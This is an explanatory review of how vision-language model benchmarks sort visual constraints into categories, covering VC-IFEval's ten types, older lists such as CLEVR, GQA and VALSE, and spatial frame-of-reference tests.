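# Categories of visual constraint in benchmarks for vision-language models

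## What is a visual constraint, and which kinds are there?

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal large language model, takes an image and text as input and answers in text. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. An encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical units called tokens, and a language model takes in those tokens together with the words of the request and writes its response one token at a time. Researchers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of marking the responses. Many benchmarks sort their items into categories such as spatial position, counting, text reading or mood, so that a model gets a score for each category as well as an overall score.

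Some items have a ground truth, a correct answer that the benchmark's makers recorded in advance. When there is none, a second model, called a judge model, usually marks the responses. In both cases, a model can be right without using the image. If the question is what colour the fire engine is, "red" is a good guess even without the picture. Expectations that a model takes from text alone are called language priors. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) trace them to the phrasing of the question and to the world knowledge a model has memorised.

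The word "constraint" comes from research on instruction following, the ability to do what a user asks in the way the user asks for it. *MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats an instruction as a task with several constraints attached. For example, "Write a caption for this photograph" is a task, while "Use between 20 and 30 words" and "do not mention any colour" are constraints on how to carry it out.

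### Output constraints and visual constraints

An output constraint is a condition on the form of the response, such as "Answer in three paragraphs", that anyone can check without seeing the image. Research on text-only models deals almost entirely with output constraints. *MulDimIF* (2025) divides them into content (such as required keywords), format, language and length. MM-IFEval, Ding and colleagues' benchmark for models that also take images, has 32 kinds of constraint, including a fixed number of paragraphs, semicolons in place of full stops, and a set opening phrase.

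A program can check many of these conditions by counting words or matching strings. In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) credit IFEval, an early text-only benchmark, with introducing such constraints. Ding and colleagues could write checking functions for only 10 of their 32 kinds of constraint and left others, such as tone or the imitation of a sports commentator, to a judge model. The main division in *ComplexIF* (2026) is similar, between format constraints checked by a program and open-ended semantic instructions checked by a judge model. This division is easy to confuse with the one between output and visual constraints. Tone, for example, needs a judge model but is not a visual constraint, because the model can assess it without the picture.

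A visual constraint is a condition that a model can meet reliably only by looking at the image. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a description of what the pedestrians on a busy street are doing, with nothing about vehicles or buildings. To comply, a model has to find the pedestrians. The paper introduced VC-IFEval, a benchmark of 300 items built around such constraints.

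He and colleagues base their case for a new benchmark partly on an item from MM-IFEval. It asks the model to explain, as the photographer, why the picture was worth taking, with constraints on paragraphs, a title, sub-lists and the style of a journal entry. When they withheld the image, the model wrote about a moment of stillness in a city street, and they judged that it had fully satisfied the textual constraints. The criticism is fair to the 300 MM-IFEval items that carry output constraints, but less fair to the other 100, which Ding and colleagues tied to the image and supplied with ground truth. One of those 100 shows a poster and asks which letters remain after covering its right half, listed from top to bottom and left to right with commas between them. This item combines an output constraint, the commas, with a visual constraint, the covered half.

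An ordinary visual question differs from both because the question is the whole request. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the basic arrangement as a function from an image and a query to an answer, with "What color is the car?" as an example. A constraint is attached to some other task, so a response needs both a correct answer and compliance, which means satisfying the stated condition. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) shows that a response can have one without the other. In one of its cases, a model correctly named a fruit as an orange but gave only two of the four coordinates the format required. In another, it followed the format but called the orange a banana.

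Some constraints fall between the two kinds. Yeo and Kim's benchmark, VSysBench, has 22 subcategories that range from purely textual directives to fully visual ones. One condition requires the model to adopt a certain persona only if a person appears in the image. The model needs the image to determine whether the rule applies, but can then follow it with words alone.

Visual constraints tend to be harder for models than other kinds. Yeo and Kim scored 16 models on how often they answered correctly and also met the constraint. When the user's request did not conflict with the constraint, 14 of the models scored lowest on the visual category out of five. The other two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored lowest on background knowledge, and the gaps were small for the strongest models. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) found a similar pattern with video in *VCIFBench*. All ten models they tested did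 worst on content constraints, most of which depend on the footage. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, met 71% of these, compared with 91 to 95% of the constraints on format, style and structure.

### The ten types in VC-IFEval

He et al. sort visual constraints into ten types in two groups. A model picks from these types when it writes the instructions for an image. Other benchmarks have longer or shorter lists, but few state their types as explicitly.

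The first group, "objective and analytical", covers what a viewer can observe directly. Spatial constraints concern the position and arrangement of objects, as in a request to describe only the upper-right quadrant. Attribute constraints concern properties such as colour, texture, material or physical state. Comparative constraints ask for a comparison between objects or regions, such as comparing two vehicles by size, colour and purpose. Counting and numerical constraints ask for an exact number, such as how many blue chairs there are. The last type, text reading and grounding, requires a model to transcribe or interpret words in the image, or to link them to their location. Papers often call text reading optical character recognition (OCR).

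The second group, "inferential and creative", goes beyond what is visible. Causal and temporal constraints deal with the order of events, their causes and what may happen next. Affective and atmospheric constraints deal with mood and how light or colour produces it. Perspective and role-play constraints change the viewpoint, for example by having a model describe a playground as a child on the swing would. Hypothetical and counterfactual constraints require the model to describe how the scene would differ under other conditions, such as at night. Abstract and conceptual constraints connect visible details to an idea such as unity or isolation.

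### One photograph, ten constraints

Suppose a photograph shows a street just after rain. On the left is a café with five chairs outside, three blue and two red, and a sign over the door with the words OPEN TILL 6. In the middle, a white van has stopped at a crossing, and a woman in a dark green coat is walking across towards the camera. On the right, a red bicycle leans against a lamp post. A boy sits on the café step, looking across the road. Each row of the table adds one constraint to the task of describing this photograph.

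| Type | Constraint | Does a single correct answer exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Describe only what is in the right half of the picture. | No single description, but the image largely settles which objects may appear in it |
| Attribute | State the colour of the bicycle. | Yes: red |
| Comparative | Say which is darker, the woman's coat or the van. | Yes: the coat |
| Counting and numerical | Count the blue chairs. | Yes: three |
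| Text reading and grounding | Transcribe the sign over the café door. | Yes: OPEN TILL 6 |
| Causal and temporal | Predict what the van will do next. | No, though driving on once the woman has crossed is the likeliest |
| Affective and atmospheric | Explain how the light and the wet road affect the mood. | No |
| Perspective and role-play | Describe the street as the boy on the step sees it. | No, though his position limits what he could see |
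| Hypothetical and counterfactual | Explain how the scene would differ at midnight. | No, though some changes, such as the darker sky, are safe to expect |
| Abstract and conceptual | Relate the scene to the idea of waiting. | No |

In this example, every constraint with a single correct answer belongs to the objective group. Whether a constraint has one depends on its wording as much as its type. He and colleagues' example of an attribute constraint asks how the texture and material of a brick wall contribute to the scene, which is a matter of opinion even though the material itself is a fact. Conversely, "say whether it has rained recently" is a causal constraint, but the wet road makes the answer nearly certain. Two careful people could disagree even about the spatial constraint, because the van stands across the middle of the picture and may or may not count as being in the right half.

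Whether a constraint is visual also depends on its wording. If the example in the comparative row had been whether the van or the bicycle is larger, a model could have answered from its language priors. A benchmark would probably still classify the request as a comparison, but it would not meet the definition of a visual constraint. He and colleagues recognize this problem, and their scoring compares each response with one that the same model writes without the image.

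### Filters and added tasks

The ten types of constraint fall into two groups, filters and added tasks. A filter, such as "Describe only the right half", limits what the response may talk about, and a model breaks it by mentioning the café in the left half. An added task, such as "Count the blue chairs", requires something the description would not otherwise contain, and a model fails it by leaving out the number or getting it wrong. A cautious model can pass a strict filter by writing only one sentence about the bicycle, but it still has to count the chairs correctly to pass the added task.

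He and colleagues illustrate their types with ten examples. Only the spatial one is plainly a filter, which cuts material from the response. Eight others add a task, such as explaining, comparing, counting, transcribing or predicting. Role-play fits neither description well because it recasts the whole response. The pedestrian example that opens their paper best conveys the idea of a visual constraint, but it is also a filter and therefore unlike most of the ten.

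He and colleagues supply 18 task templates, from which a model chooses before it adds constraints to an image. The tasks include counting the chairs visible in the scene, comparing two people, describing the mood, predicting what happens next, and describing how the scene would look at night. Nearly the same requests appear among the constraints. Counting chairs, for example, is in both tables, and nothing in the request itself shows whether it is a task or a constraint.

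Xu and colleagues' VCIFBench separates constraints from tasks. Focusing on certain aspects and including or excluding certain visible items count as constraints. Describing a spatial arrangement, identifying cause and effect, predicting, reasoning about a counterfactual and playing a role count as tasks. Several of VC-IFEval's ten types are therefore tasks in VCIFBench. The two categories overlap in places. A persona is also a style constraint, and "counterfactual" is also a structure constraint, which requires the response to set out observed facts, then a change, then the predicted outcome. Still, the scheme distinguishes what a model must work out from how it must shape the result, which VC-IFEval's single list does not.

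Xu and colleagues also distinguish constraints by how strictly they filter content. Under "exclusion" the response must not mention the named items at all, while under "focus" it must give most of its content to the named aspects. The difference matters when several constraints apply at once, as in VC-IFEval, where the prompt for writing instructions requires six types per image. In one sample set for a street scene, the model must focus on the people and vehicles in the left half, compare the crowd in the foreground with the crowd behind it, and count the vehicles on the main street. A response can meet all three because "focus" only requires emphasis. If it were a strict filter, the other two constraints could force the model to break it.

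### The word "reasoning"

The literature on these categories uses "reasoning" very loosely. He et al. present all ten types, including colour and counting, as aspects of visual reasoning. Singla et al. divide 540 images into six "reasoning categories", one of which is text reading. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) groups its ten categories under perceptual, structural and conceptual reasoning. The survey by Ke et al. divides visual reasoning into perception and logic, with examples ranging from the colour of a car to multi-step deductions.

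Some researchers use the word "reasoning" more narrowly. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) splits the ability into three parts: extracting information from the image, carrying that information correctly into later steps, and drawing inferences when no image is present. It calls only the third part reasoning. The narrower usage is useful in practice because a low score on a "reasoning" test can come from a failure to extract information from the image. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) examined abstract puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few pictures. Manual inspection of the models' written reasoning showed that about 80% of the failures came from misperceiving objects in the pictures. The same models did significantly better when a separate first stage described the images in words.

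## Where do the lists of categories come from?

Most benchmarks that sort their items have their own list of categories, and the lists differ even on simple things such as spatial position. VC-IFEval has a category for it. GQA, a set of questions about photographs, counts position among an object's attributes. CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn solids, has no spatial category, although many of its questions depend on what is behind or to the left of something else. These differences come mainly from how researchers drew up their lists.

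The lists come mainly from five methods: writing each question as a program, starting from the grammar of captions, sorting questions or tasks, collecting images that a model confuses, and writing a pool of types for another model to turn into instructions. A few lists come from human psychological tests or from statistics on model scores. Each method gives a different reason for separating two categories, and some of these reasons are much easier to test than others. Several lists date from before 2025. Newer benchmarks still use many of their categories, but the model scores reported with the older lists are now only of historical interest.

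### Programs that run on a known scene

The most exact definitions come from artificial images. For *CLEVR*, Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) generated 100,000 pictures of simple solids and about a million questions about them. Each picture contains three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. Because a computer places the objects before it draws the picture, the researchers have a complete record of the scene, called a scene graph, which lists every object's attributes and position relative to the others.

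Every question has a program, a series of elementary operations that a computer can run on the scene graph to get the answer. The last operation to run determines the question's type. There are five broad types:

- **Exist:** "Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing?"
- **Count:** "How many red cubes are there?"
- **Compare integer:** "Are there fewer cubes than red things?"
- **Query attribute:** "What color is the thing right of the red sphere?"
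- **Compare attribute:** "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?"

(The paper also speaks of 90 "question families", but these are the templates that supply the wording and the programs.)

One example is the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", asked about a picture of a grey cylinder with a large brown cube behind it and a small brown cube in front. The program has seven steps.

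1. Take all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep only the cylinders. One remains.
3. Confirm that there is exactly one.
4. Find everything behind it, which is the large cube.
5. Keep only the cubes. The large cube remains.
6. Confirm that there is exactly one.
7. Read its colour: brown.

CLEVR classes this question as "query attribute" because its last step reads a colour. But a model also has to recognise shapes and work out which objects are behind others, and a mistake at any step can produce a wrong answer. Spatial position is therefore part of several CLEVR question types rather than a separate type.

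Programs also let researchers check whether answering a question requires every step. Johnson and colleagues removed steps from each program and ran the shortened version. In the example, both cubes are brown, so "What color is the cube?" gives the same answer in four steps, and a model can ignore the cylinder and still be right. On attribute questions, the 2016 models' error rate rose with the length of the shortened program but had no clear relation to the length of the full one.

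They made a similar check on spatial relations. Suppose a question is about the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere. If the front half of the picture has only one purple cube, a model can find it without using the sphere's position. The researchers replaced "in front of the sphere" with "in the front half of the picture" in the programs, and likewise for the other directions, then set aside every question whose answer stayed the same. The best model of the time did significantly worse on the remaining attribute questions, because much of its apparent skill with spatial relations had come from looking in the right part of the picture.

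No other method makes errors in the labels so easy to find. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, also credits CLEVR's design with making its questions less ambiguous than questions about natural photographs. The drawback is a very limited world. The everyday meaning of "behind" depends on context, so Johnson and colleagues replaced it with a fixed direction along the ground, away from the camera. Nothing in the pictures has a mood, a purpose or writing on it. A program can show that a question does not need a certain step, but the researchers chose the steps, and a model might divide the work quite differently.

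*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applied the method to 113,000 photographs. Its scene graphs came from Visual Genome, a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, attributes and relations. For the question "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program selects the table, checks that it is white, moves to the apple on it and reads the colour.

GQA gives each question two labels. The structural type depends on the last operation, which may verify a fact, answer an open question, choose between two options, combine conditions logically or compare objects. The semantic type is the subject of the question: the existence of an object, an attribute, a category of object, a relation, or the scene as a whole. The apple question is an open question about an attribute. Two labels describe a question more fully than one, but they still leave it unclear where spatial position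 belongs. Questions about an object's location fall under "attribute", while questions that ask for the subject or object of a relation, such as what a girl is wearing, fall under "relation".

With photographs, the programs are only as reliable as the human labels. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, had already found that some of Visual Genome's labels were missing and others were duplicated. Hudson and Manning cleaned the labels and avoided questions that may have several right answers, such as what is on the table. Some errors will remain after any such cleaning. If a table holds two apples of different colours and only one is labelled, the program will return that apple's colour, and the benchmark will mark a model wrong for naming the other colour.

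### Starting from grammar

The categories in *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) come from linguistics, which already has names for the ways a caption can be false. The benchmark tests whether models can tell a correct caption from a foil, a false caption made by changing a word or phrase in the correct one. Each of its six parts covers one linguistic phenomenon.

| Part | True caption and foil |
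|---|---|
| Existence | There are no animals shown / There are animals shown |
| Plurality | some flowers / exactly one flower |
| Counting | four zebras / six zebras |
| Spatial relations | a cat plays with a knife on a table / underneath a table |
| Actions | a man shouts at a woman / a woman shouts at a man |
| Coreference | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No / Yes |

An item's category depends on which words in the caption were changed. Changing a numeral makes a counting item, and changing a preposition makes a spatial one. The rest of the caption stays the same, so there is little doubt about an item's label. However, these categories are based on language and may not match differences in what a model has to see. Plurality and counting are separate parts of VALSE, though both depend on how many objects are in the picture. "On", "in" and "behind" all belong to spatial relations,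 though "on" concerns support, "in" concerns containment and "behind" concerns depth.

Parcalabescu and colleagues tested their categories on GPT-1 and GPT-2, two language models that cannot take images. Each model picked the more probable sentence from a caption and its foil. On most of the tests, the models scored close to chance, which is 50%. But GPT-1 reached 77.2% on spatial relations, and GPT-2 reached 76.9% on actions where the two participants had changed places. These scores are higher because many foils, such as "A ball throws a tennis player," are odd whatever the image shows.

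A high score on spatial relations in VALSE is therefore weak evidence of spatial ability. Better foils could fix this, so the category itself is not necessarily at fault. The counting part guards against this kind of problem in one of its three versions, where every true caption has a number of four or more and every foil has a number from zero to three. Small numbers are more common in captions, so a model that simply prefers them will choose the foils and do badly.

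Three annotators also checked each item by viewing the image with both captions. The researchers kept an item if at least two annotators picked the true caption and rejected the foil. About 88% of the items passed. This establishes that the answers are right, but the annotators did not say which ability each item required.

### Sorting questions, tasks and abilities

By 2017 researchers had large collections of questions about photographs but few useful ways to divide them. The most popular collection had three types: "yes/no", "number" and "other". Kafle and Kanan assembled 1.65 million questions into a new benchmark, TDIUC, and chose twelve types to cover both standard computer vision tasks and some newer ones. The types are object presence, finer identification of objects (what kind of furniture is this?), counting, colour, other attributes, activities, sports, position, scene, sentiment,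 object uses, and absurd questions. Absurd questions concern something that is not in the picture, and the correct answer is "Does Not Apply".

Questions from older collections were sorted largely by their wording. A question went under colour if it contained the word "color" and had a common colour as its answer, and under counting if it began with "How many" and had a small whole number as its answer. Rules like these are quick and consistent, but they can miss what answering a question requires. "What color is the jacket of the man on the far left?" is a colour question under the rule, though a model could easily fail it by identifying the wrong man.

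Kafle and Kanan generated other questions from the images' labels, which limited what a category could contain. They tried to write questions about what is above or below an object, but the results were unreliable, so the generated position questions are about left and right. They wrote sport questions for images whose labels included equipment from only one sport. A model may only need to recognise a tennis racket to answer one of these, in which case the question would test object recognition.

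The types also differ enormously in size. There are about 657,000 questions about object presence but only 521 about the uses of objects, because people had to write those by hand. To stop the largest types from dominating the overall score, Kafle and Kanan averaged the scores of the twelve types instead of pooling all the questions.

Later benchmarks tend to begin with a list of abilities and then find or write questions to fit. MMBench, which Yuan Liu and colleagues released in 2023, has three levels. It divides perception and reasoning into six groups, and those into twenty abilities, including image emotion, attribute comparison, spatial relationship, text reading and future prediction. Users can report results at any level, but each ability can belong to only one group. Counting, for instance, is part of object localisation and has no score of its own.

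Weihao Yu and colleagues avoided this restriction in MM-Vet, also from 2023. They defined only six capabilities: recognition, knowledge, text reading, spatial awareness, language generation and maths. A question can have several labels, and the 218 questions cover sixteen combinations. Reading the prices on a menu and adding them up, for example, needs both text reading and maths. This is a more accurate way to label a question like the one about the man's jacket. But the six capabilities are broad. Recognition includes objects, attributes and counting, so a low score for it could have many causes.

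BLINK, by Xingyu Fu and colleagues (2024), builds its list from fourteen tasks, drawn mainly from computer vision research. People can do most of them almost at a glance. The tasks include judging which of two points is nearer to the camera, finding the same point in two photographs, completing a jigsaw, detecting a fake image, and counting. Each task has a clear definition and usually a long history of research. That makes the tasks easy to tell apart, but two tasks can still depend on the same ability.

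The authors' judgement is the main justification for the boundaries in all of these lists. Researchers can test the boundaries by having other people label the questions without seeing the original labels, or by changing a model and checking which categories' scores change. Kafle and Kanan did something like the second in 2017 when they compared one model with and without an attention mechanism, a component that gives more weight to the relevant parts of an image. The mechanism raised the colour score by nearly 12 points and the counting score by less than one. The two categories evidently measured different things, even though both require a model to find the right objects.

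### Collecting images that a model confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Shengbang Tong and colleagues, 2024) starts from models' failures, whereas the methods described so far start from an idea of what models should be able to do. Many vision-language models at the time used CLIP, an image encoder trained on images and their captions. The researchers searched for pairs of images that CLIP encoded almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, encoded very differently. CLIP has probably failed to encode a visible difference between the images in such a pair.

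People then wrote a question about the difference between the images in each pair, such as which way an animal is facing. The benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. The researchers then gave the questions to GPT-4, a language model, and asked it to find general patterns. It produced nine: orientation and direction, the presence of specific features, state and condition, quantity, position and relations, colour and appearance, physical structure, text, and viewpoint.

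The strength of this method is that every item reflects a difference that a real system missed. Researchers might never have thought to separate orientation from position on their own. But the evidence supports the choice of items better than the choice of categories. The search found the pairs, while a language model derived the nine patterns from the questions, and another model or prompt might have returned a different number. The list also depends on CLIP. A newer encoder would confuse different pairs, so repeating the search with one could show that some patterns no longer matter and that others are missing.

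### A pool of types that models fill in

He et al. wrote the ten types in VC-IFEval themselves, as a "constraint pool", and built a pipeline, VC-IFEngine, in which models turn the types into instructions for particular images.

The pipeline first discards images that score below 0.5 on IC9600, a model that rates how much visual information an image contains. Since the average score in the researchers' sample was about 0.5, this removes roughly half of the images. Very cluttered scenes can also cause trouble, so a second model that recognises objects helps select images with clear contents. The filtering probably affects some categories more than others. For example, a plain photograph of a single sign would be a good test of text reading, but it might not contain enough visual information to pass.

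Next, each image needs a task. If it already has one, a model decides whether the task is open-ended enough to allow visual constraints and, if so, rewrites it to suit the image. Otherwise, the model picks and adapts one of the 18 templates.

In the third stage, a model receives the image, the task and the pool, and selects the six constraint types that seem most relevant. It rewrites each as a specific constraint and checks the set for contradictions, excessive overlap and departures from the task. In the street-scene set described earlier, the other three constraints are about the view of a police officer near the barrier, the colour contrast between the street lights and the sky, and the way the lighting conveys vibrancy. The six constraints cover the spatial, comparative, perspective, attribute, counting and affective types, but not text reading, cause, counterfactual change or abstract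 meaning.

People then resolved ambiguities in the benchmark items, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checked for any remaining conflicts.

He and colleagues do not say how they arrived at the ten types. They write that each type reflects a distinct perspective on visual understanding, but they cite no earlier list as the source, report no survey of what users ask for, and do not explain why there are ten. Most of the types will seem sensible to anyone who has used these models, but the boundaries rest on the researchers' judgement alone.

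Their own examples show that the boundaries are loose. The counterfactual example is about how the scene's atmosphere would change at night, so it is also a question about atmosphere. The affective example is about how lighting and colour create a mood, and colour is an attribute. The contrast between the street lights and the sky could be an attribute or a comparison. A simple test would be to have two people sort a few hundred finished constraints into types and see how often they agreed. He and colleagues had people check 400 samples from their training data, with good agreement, but those people judged only whether responses met the constraints and which of two responses was better, so the types went unchecked.

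Another weakness of the rewriting step is that it can put the answer in the instruction, so a model could comply without looking at the image. In training data from the same pipeline, one instruction for a photograph of a conference room is to focus on the arrangement of the chairs, "which are symmetrically aligned on both sides". Another, for a ski resort, is to compare how crowded two areas are, and it includes the fact that the area near the lifts is more crowded. These constraints are still spatial or comparative, but they are no longer visual in the sense that the benchmark needs. Human editors may have removed such cases from the 300 benchmark items.

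Faulty boundaries between the types would do little harm to VC-IFEval's published results, because He and colleagues use the types to write varied instructions and report only an overall score for each model. The boundaries would matter a great deal to anyone using the benchmark to find a particular model's weaknesses. Such a user would also need to know how many constraints of each type there are, because a model chose the types for each image and may have favoured some.

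### Groups of output constraints and levels of difficulty

VC-IFEngine closely resembles MM-IFEngine, the earlier pipeline that Ding and colleagues used to build MM-IFEval. Both filter images with the same two models, generate tasks and then add constraints from a pool. They differ mainly in what the pool contains.

Ding and colleagues say that their categories come from "daily use cases and existing research", which explains more than He and colleagues do but is still hard to check. The 32 types fall into six uneven groups: language and formatting has 14 types, actions such as playing a role or adopting a tone has seven, keywords has four, text length has three, and mathematics and rhetoric have two each. Almost all of these are output constraints, so they can differ from VC-IFEval's categories even when the names match. "Perspective" in MM-IFEval means writing in the first or second person,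 whereas in VC-IFEval it means describing the scene from another position or role.

The 100 MM-IFEval questions that depend on the image fall into 13 classes, mostly by the kind of image, such as web page, diagram or poster. A developer could see from a low score for posters where a model fails, but not whether it misread the text, lost track of positions or miscounted.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MMIFEvol*, object that lists like these ignore difficulty. They separate tasks from constraints and rank each on five levels. The task levels, in order, cover the presence of an object, physical properties such as colour, the meaning of text, the reasons for an action, and open-ended description. The constraint levels, in order, cover content (answer yes or no), format, length, situation (attend to a given region of the image), and style. Pairing each task level with each constraint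 level gives 25 kinds of instruction.

The researchers justify the task levels by analogy with the path of visual information through the human brain, from the eye to areas involved in language. The analogy is loose and doesn't imply that the same things will be hard for a vision-language model. The constraint levels come from FollowBench, a benchmark for text-only models. A ranking has an advantage over an ordinary list because it can be tested. If the levels measure difficulty, scores should fall as the level rises.

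The scores that Wang and colleagues published for all 25 combinations do not follow this pattern. At every level of task, Gemini 2.0 Flash had more trouble with limits on length (level three) than with situation or style (levels four and five). Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, did worst on tasks about physical properties, which are at level two. When it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, it got 7% of these right, compared with 71% of the tasks one level higher. When the constraint was on style, it got 82% of the physical tasks right.

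Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that models have particular weaknesses and that a benchmark should test each level separately. That is fair, but the results also count against the ranking. If the same kind of task can go from very hard to fairly easy when the required format changes, its difficulty depends on the format it is paired with and on the model. The ten levels look more like ten kinds of demand than steps on two scales.

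### The ten types beside eight other lists

The table compares VC-IFEval's types with eight lists that mainly cover what a model has to see. "Yes" means the list has a category for roughly the same thing. "Partly" means the list covers it inside another category or covers only some of it.

| VC-IFEval type | CLEVR | GQA | VALSE | TDIUC | MMBench | MM-Vet | BLINK | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
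| Spatial | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attribute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Comparative | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Counting and numerical | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Text reading and grounding | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causal and temporal | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
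| Affective and atmospheric | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perspective and role-play | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Hypothetical and counterfactual | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Abstract and conceptual | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Every list includes spatial position in some form, seven of the eight include attributes and counting, and half include comparison. Text reading appears only in lists from 2023 onwards. Some categories match only roughly across lists. TDIUC's sentiment questions are about how a person feels, while VC-IFEval's affective type is about the mood of the whole scene. BLINK and MMVP deal with the camera's viewpoint, and neither requires a model to imagine being someone else.

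The lower half of the table is nearly empty, partly because these five types of constraint used to take a lot of work to mark. In the café example, none of them had a single correct answer. Before judge models became common, benchmark makers had good reason to leave out categories without recorded answers. VC-IFEval uses a judge model for everything, so it can include such categories with no extra work. VCIFBench, the video benchmark, also includes several of them. Scores for the rarest types therefore depend most on the judge.

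CLEVR, GQA, VALSE, TDIUC and MMVP all have a category for whether an object or feature is present, but VC-IFEval does not. VC-IFEval may leave it out on the assumption that any description of an image already tests this. But its judge marks only the constraints on its list, so a model that describes the café street correctly on every listed point but adds a dog that is not there can still get full marks for compliance.

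## What do spatial and viewpoint constraints test?

All eight of the older lists include spatial position in some form, but "spatial" covers several different demands. For the café photograph, they would include:

- position in the picture, as in "Describe only what is in the right half"
- relations between objects, as in "Say whether the bicycle is to the right of the van"
- depth and distance, as in "Say whether the woman or the van is nearer to the camera" or "Estimate the distance between them in metres"
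- orientation, as in "Say which way the boy is facing"
- layout across several views, as in "Here is a second photograph, taken from across the road. Say where the first photographer stood."

VC-IFEval's spatial type could include any of these. Its published example, describing the upper-right quadrant, requires a model to recognize position in the picture but not depth.

The newest models do much better on some of these than on others. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) sorts 500 questions about 20 scenes into six types. GPT-6 Astra got 98% right on height, 93% on relative position and 92% on depth, but 72% on rotation, 50% on translation (movement without turning) and 27% on distance. Each type has only about 83 questions, so small differences mean little, but depth and distance are more than 60 points apart. An overall score hides such gaps, so developers can't use it to see which kinds of question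 a model gets wrong. For example, in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 69.4% on questions that mix relations, viewpoints, arrangements and the order of events.

Even a narrow type of question can be easy in one set of pictures and hard in another. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model an image, describes how one object moves, and asks about the scene after the move. In simulated rooms, GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the left-or-right questions correctly, but only 23% of those that ask for the three nearest objects. Chance on the nearest-object questions is 5%, and people scored 25%, though the human figure is based on few answers. On the same type of question with real photographs of tabletops, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% and people scored 87%.

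### Frames of reference

Suppose a picture shows a car from the side, facing left. A woman at the left edge is looking towards the car, and a ball lies on the car's far side. Whether the ball is to the left of the car depends on the viewpoint. From the woman's position it is, because her left is the side away from the camera, where the ball lies. From the camera's position, the ball is behind the car, not to its left. From the driver's seat, the ball is on the right.

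*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a scene like this to explain frames of reference, the viewpoints from which words such as "left" get their meaning. A relative frame belongs to a viewer, such as the camera or the woman. An intrinsic frame belongs to an object with its own front, such as the car. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south.

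If a benchmark asks where the ball is and has "behind the car" as its ground truth, a model that answers "to the left of the car" gets no credit, even if that is correct from the viewpoint of the woman in the picture. The score then depends on whether the model used the same frame of reference as the benchmark's makers, as well as on whether it can locate the ball. English speakers usually adopt the camera's frame when nobody specifies one, so this causes few problems with most pictures of cups and tables. The risk is greatest when a picture contains people, vehicles or chairs, which have fronts of their own, and question writers can remove it by naming the viewpoint.

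Two benchmarks from 2023, VSR and What'sUp, pair pictures with true or false sentences about spatial relations. Lee and colleagues object that such tests overlook the choice of frame of reference. Their test, COMFORT, uses computer-drawn scenes in which a ball moves around another object in 10-degree steps, giving 36 images per scene. The model answers questions such as "From the car's viewpoint, is the ball to the left of the car?" Other versions of the question specify the camera's viewpoint, that of a woman in the scene, or no viewpoint. A relation counts as true when the ball is less than 90 degrees from the named direction, and chance accuracy is about 50%.

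When the question named the camera's viewpoint in scenes with a car or another object with a front, the best of nine models, InternLM-XComposer2, scored 86% and GPT-4o scored 78%. When it named the woman's viewpoint or the object's, all nine scored close to chance, with GPT-4o averaging about 51% across the two. GPT-4o did poorly even when told to use a viewpoint other than the camera's, so its problem was not just a preference for the camera's. These models date from 2024, and the later tests below show considerable progress.

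Languages also differ in how they apply a viewer's frame to objects that have no front. If one ball is nearer to the viewer than another, English speakers call the nearer one "in front". Hausa speakers tend to apply their own forward direction to the balls, so the farther one is in front. Tamil speakers tend to turn the frame around, which puts the nearer ball in front but swaps left and right. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed the English convention in all three languages. A benchmark translated from English with its answers unchanged would reward this and mark as wrong the answer that most Hausa speakers prefer.

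### Tests with other viewpoints and several views

Newer benchmarks often specify a viewpoint in the question. *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes questions about directions as seen from the camera and from other places in the scene. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces VSI-Bench, in which models answer questions about videos of indoor spaces. *ReVSI* (2026) rebuilds VSI-Bench with corrected answers. *MME-CC* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes three spatial tasks that require a model to combine several pictures.

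| Benchmark | What the model sees | What it must answer | Chance | People | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViewSpatial-Bench | A photograph or frames from an indoor scan | In which direction an object lies or a person looks | 26% | – | 60% (GPT-5.4 with spatial tools); 82% after training on similar questions |
| VSI-Bench | A video of an indoor space | Counts, sizes, distances, directions, routes, order of appearance | – | 79% | 73% (SpatialSpeak, trained for spatial tasks) |
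| ReVSI | A video of an indoor space | The same, without order of appearance | 31% | – | 61% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
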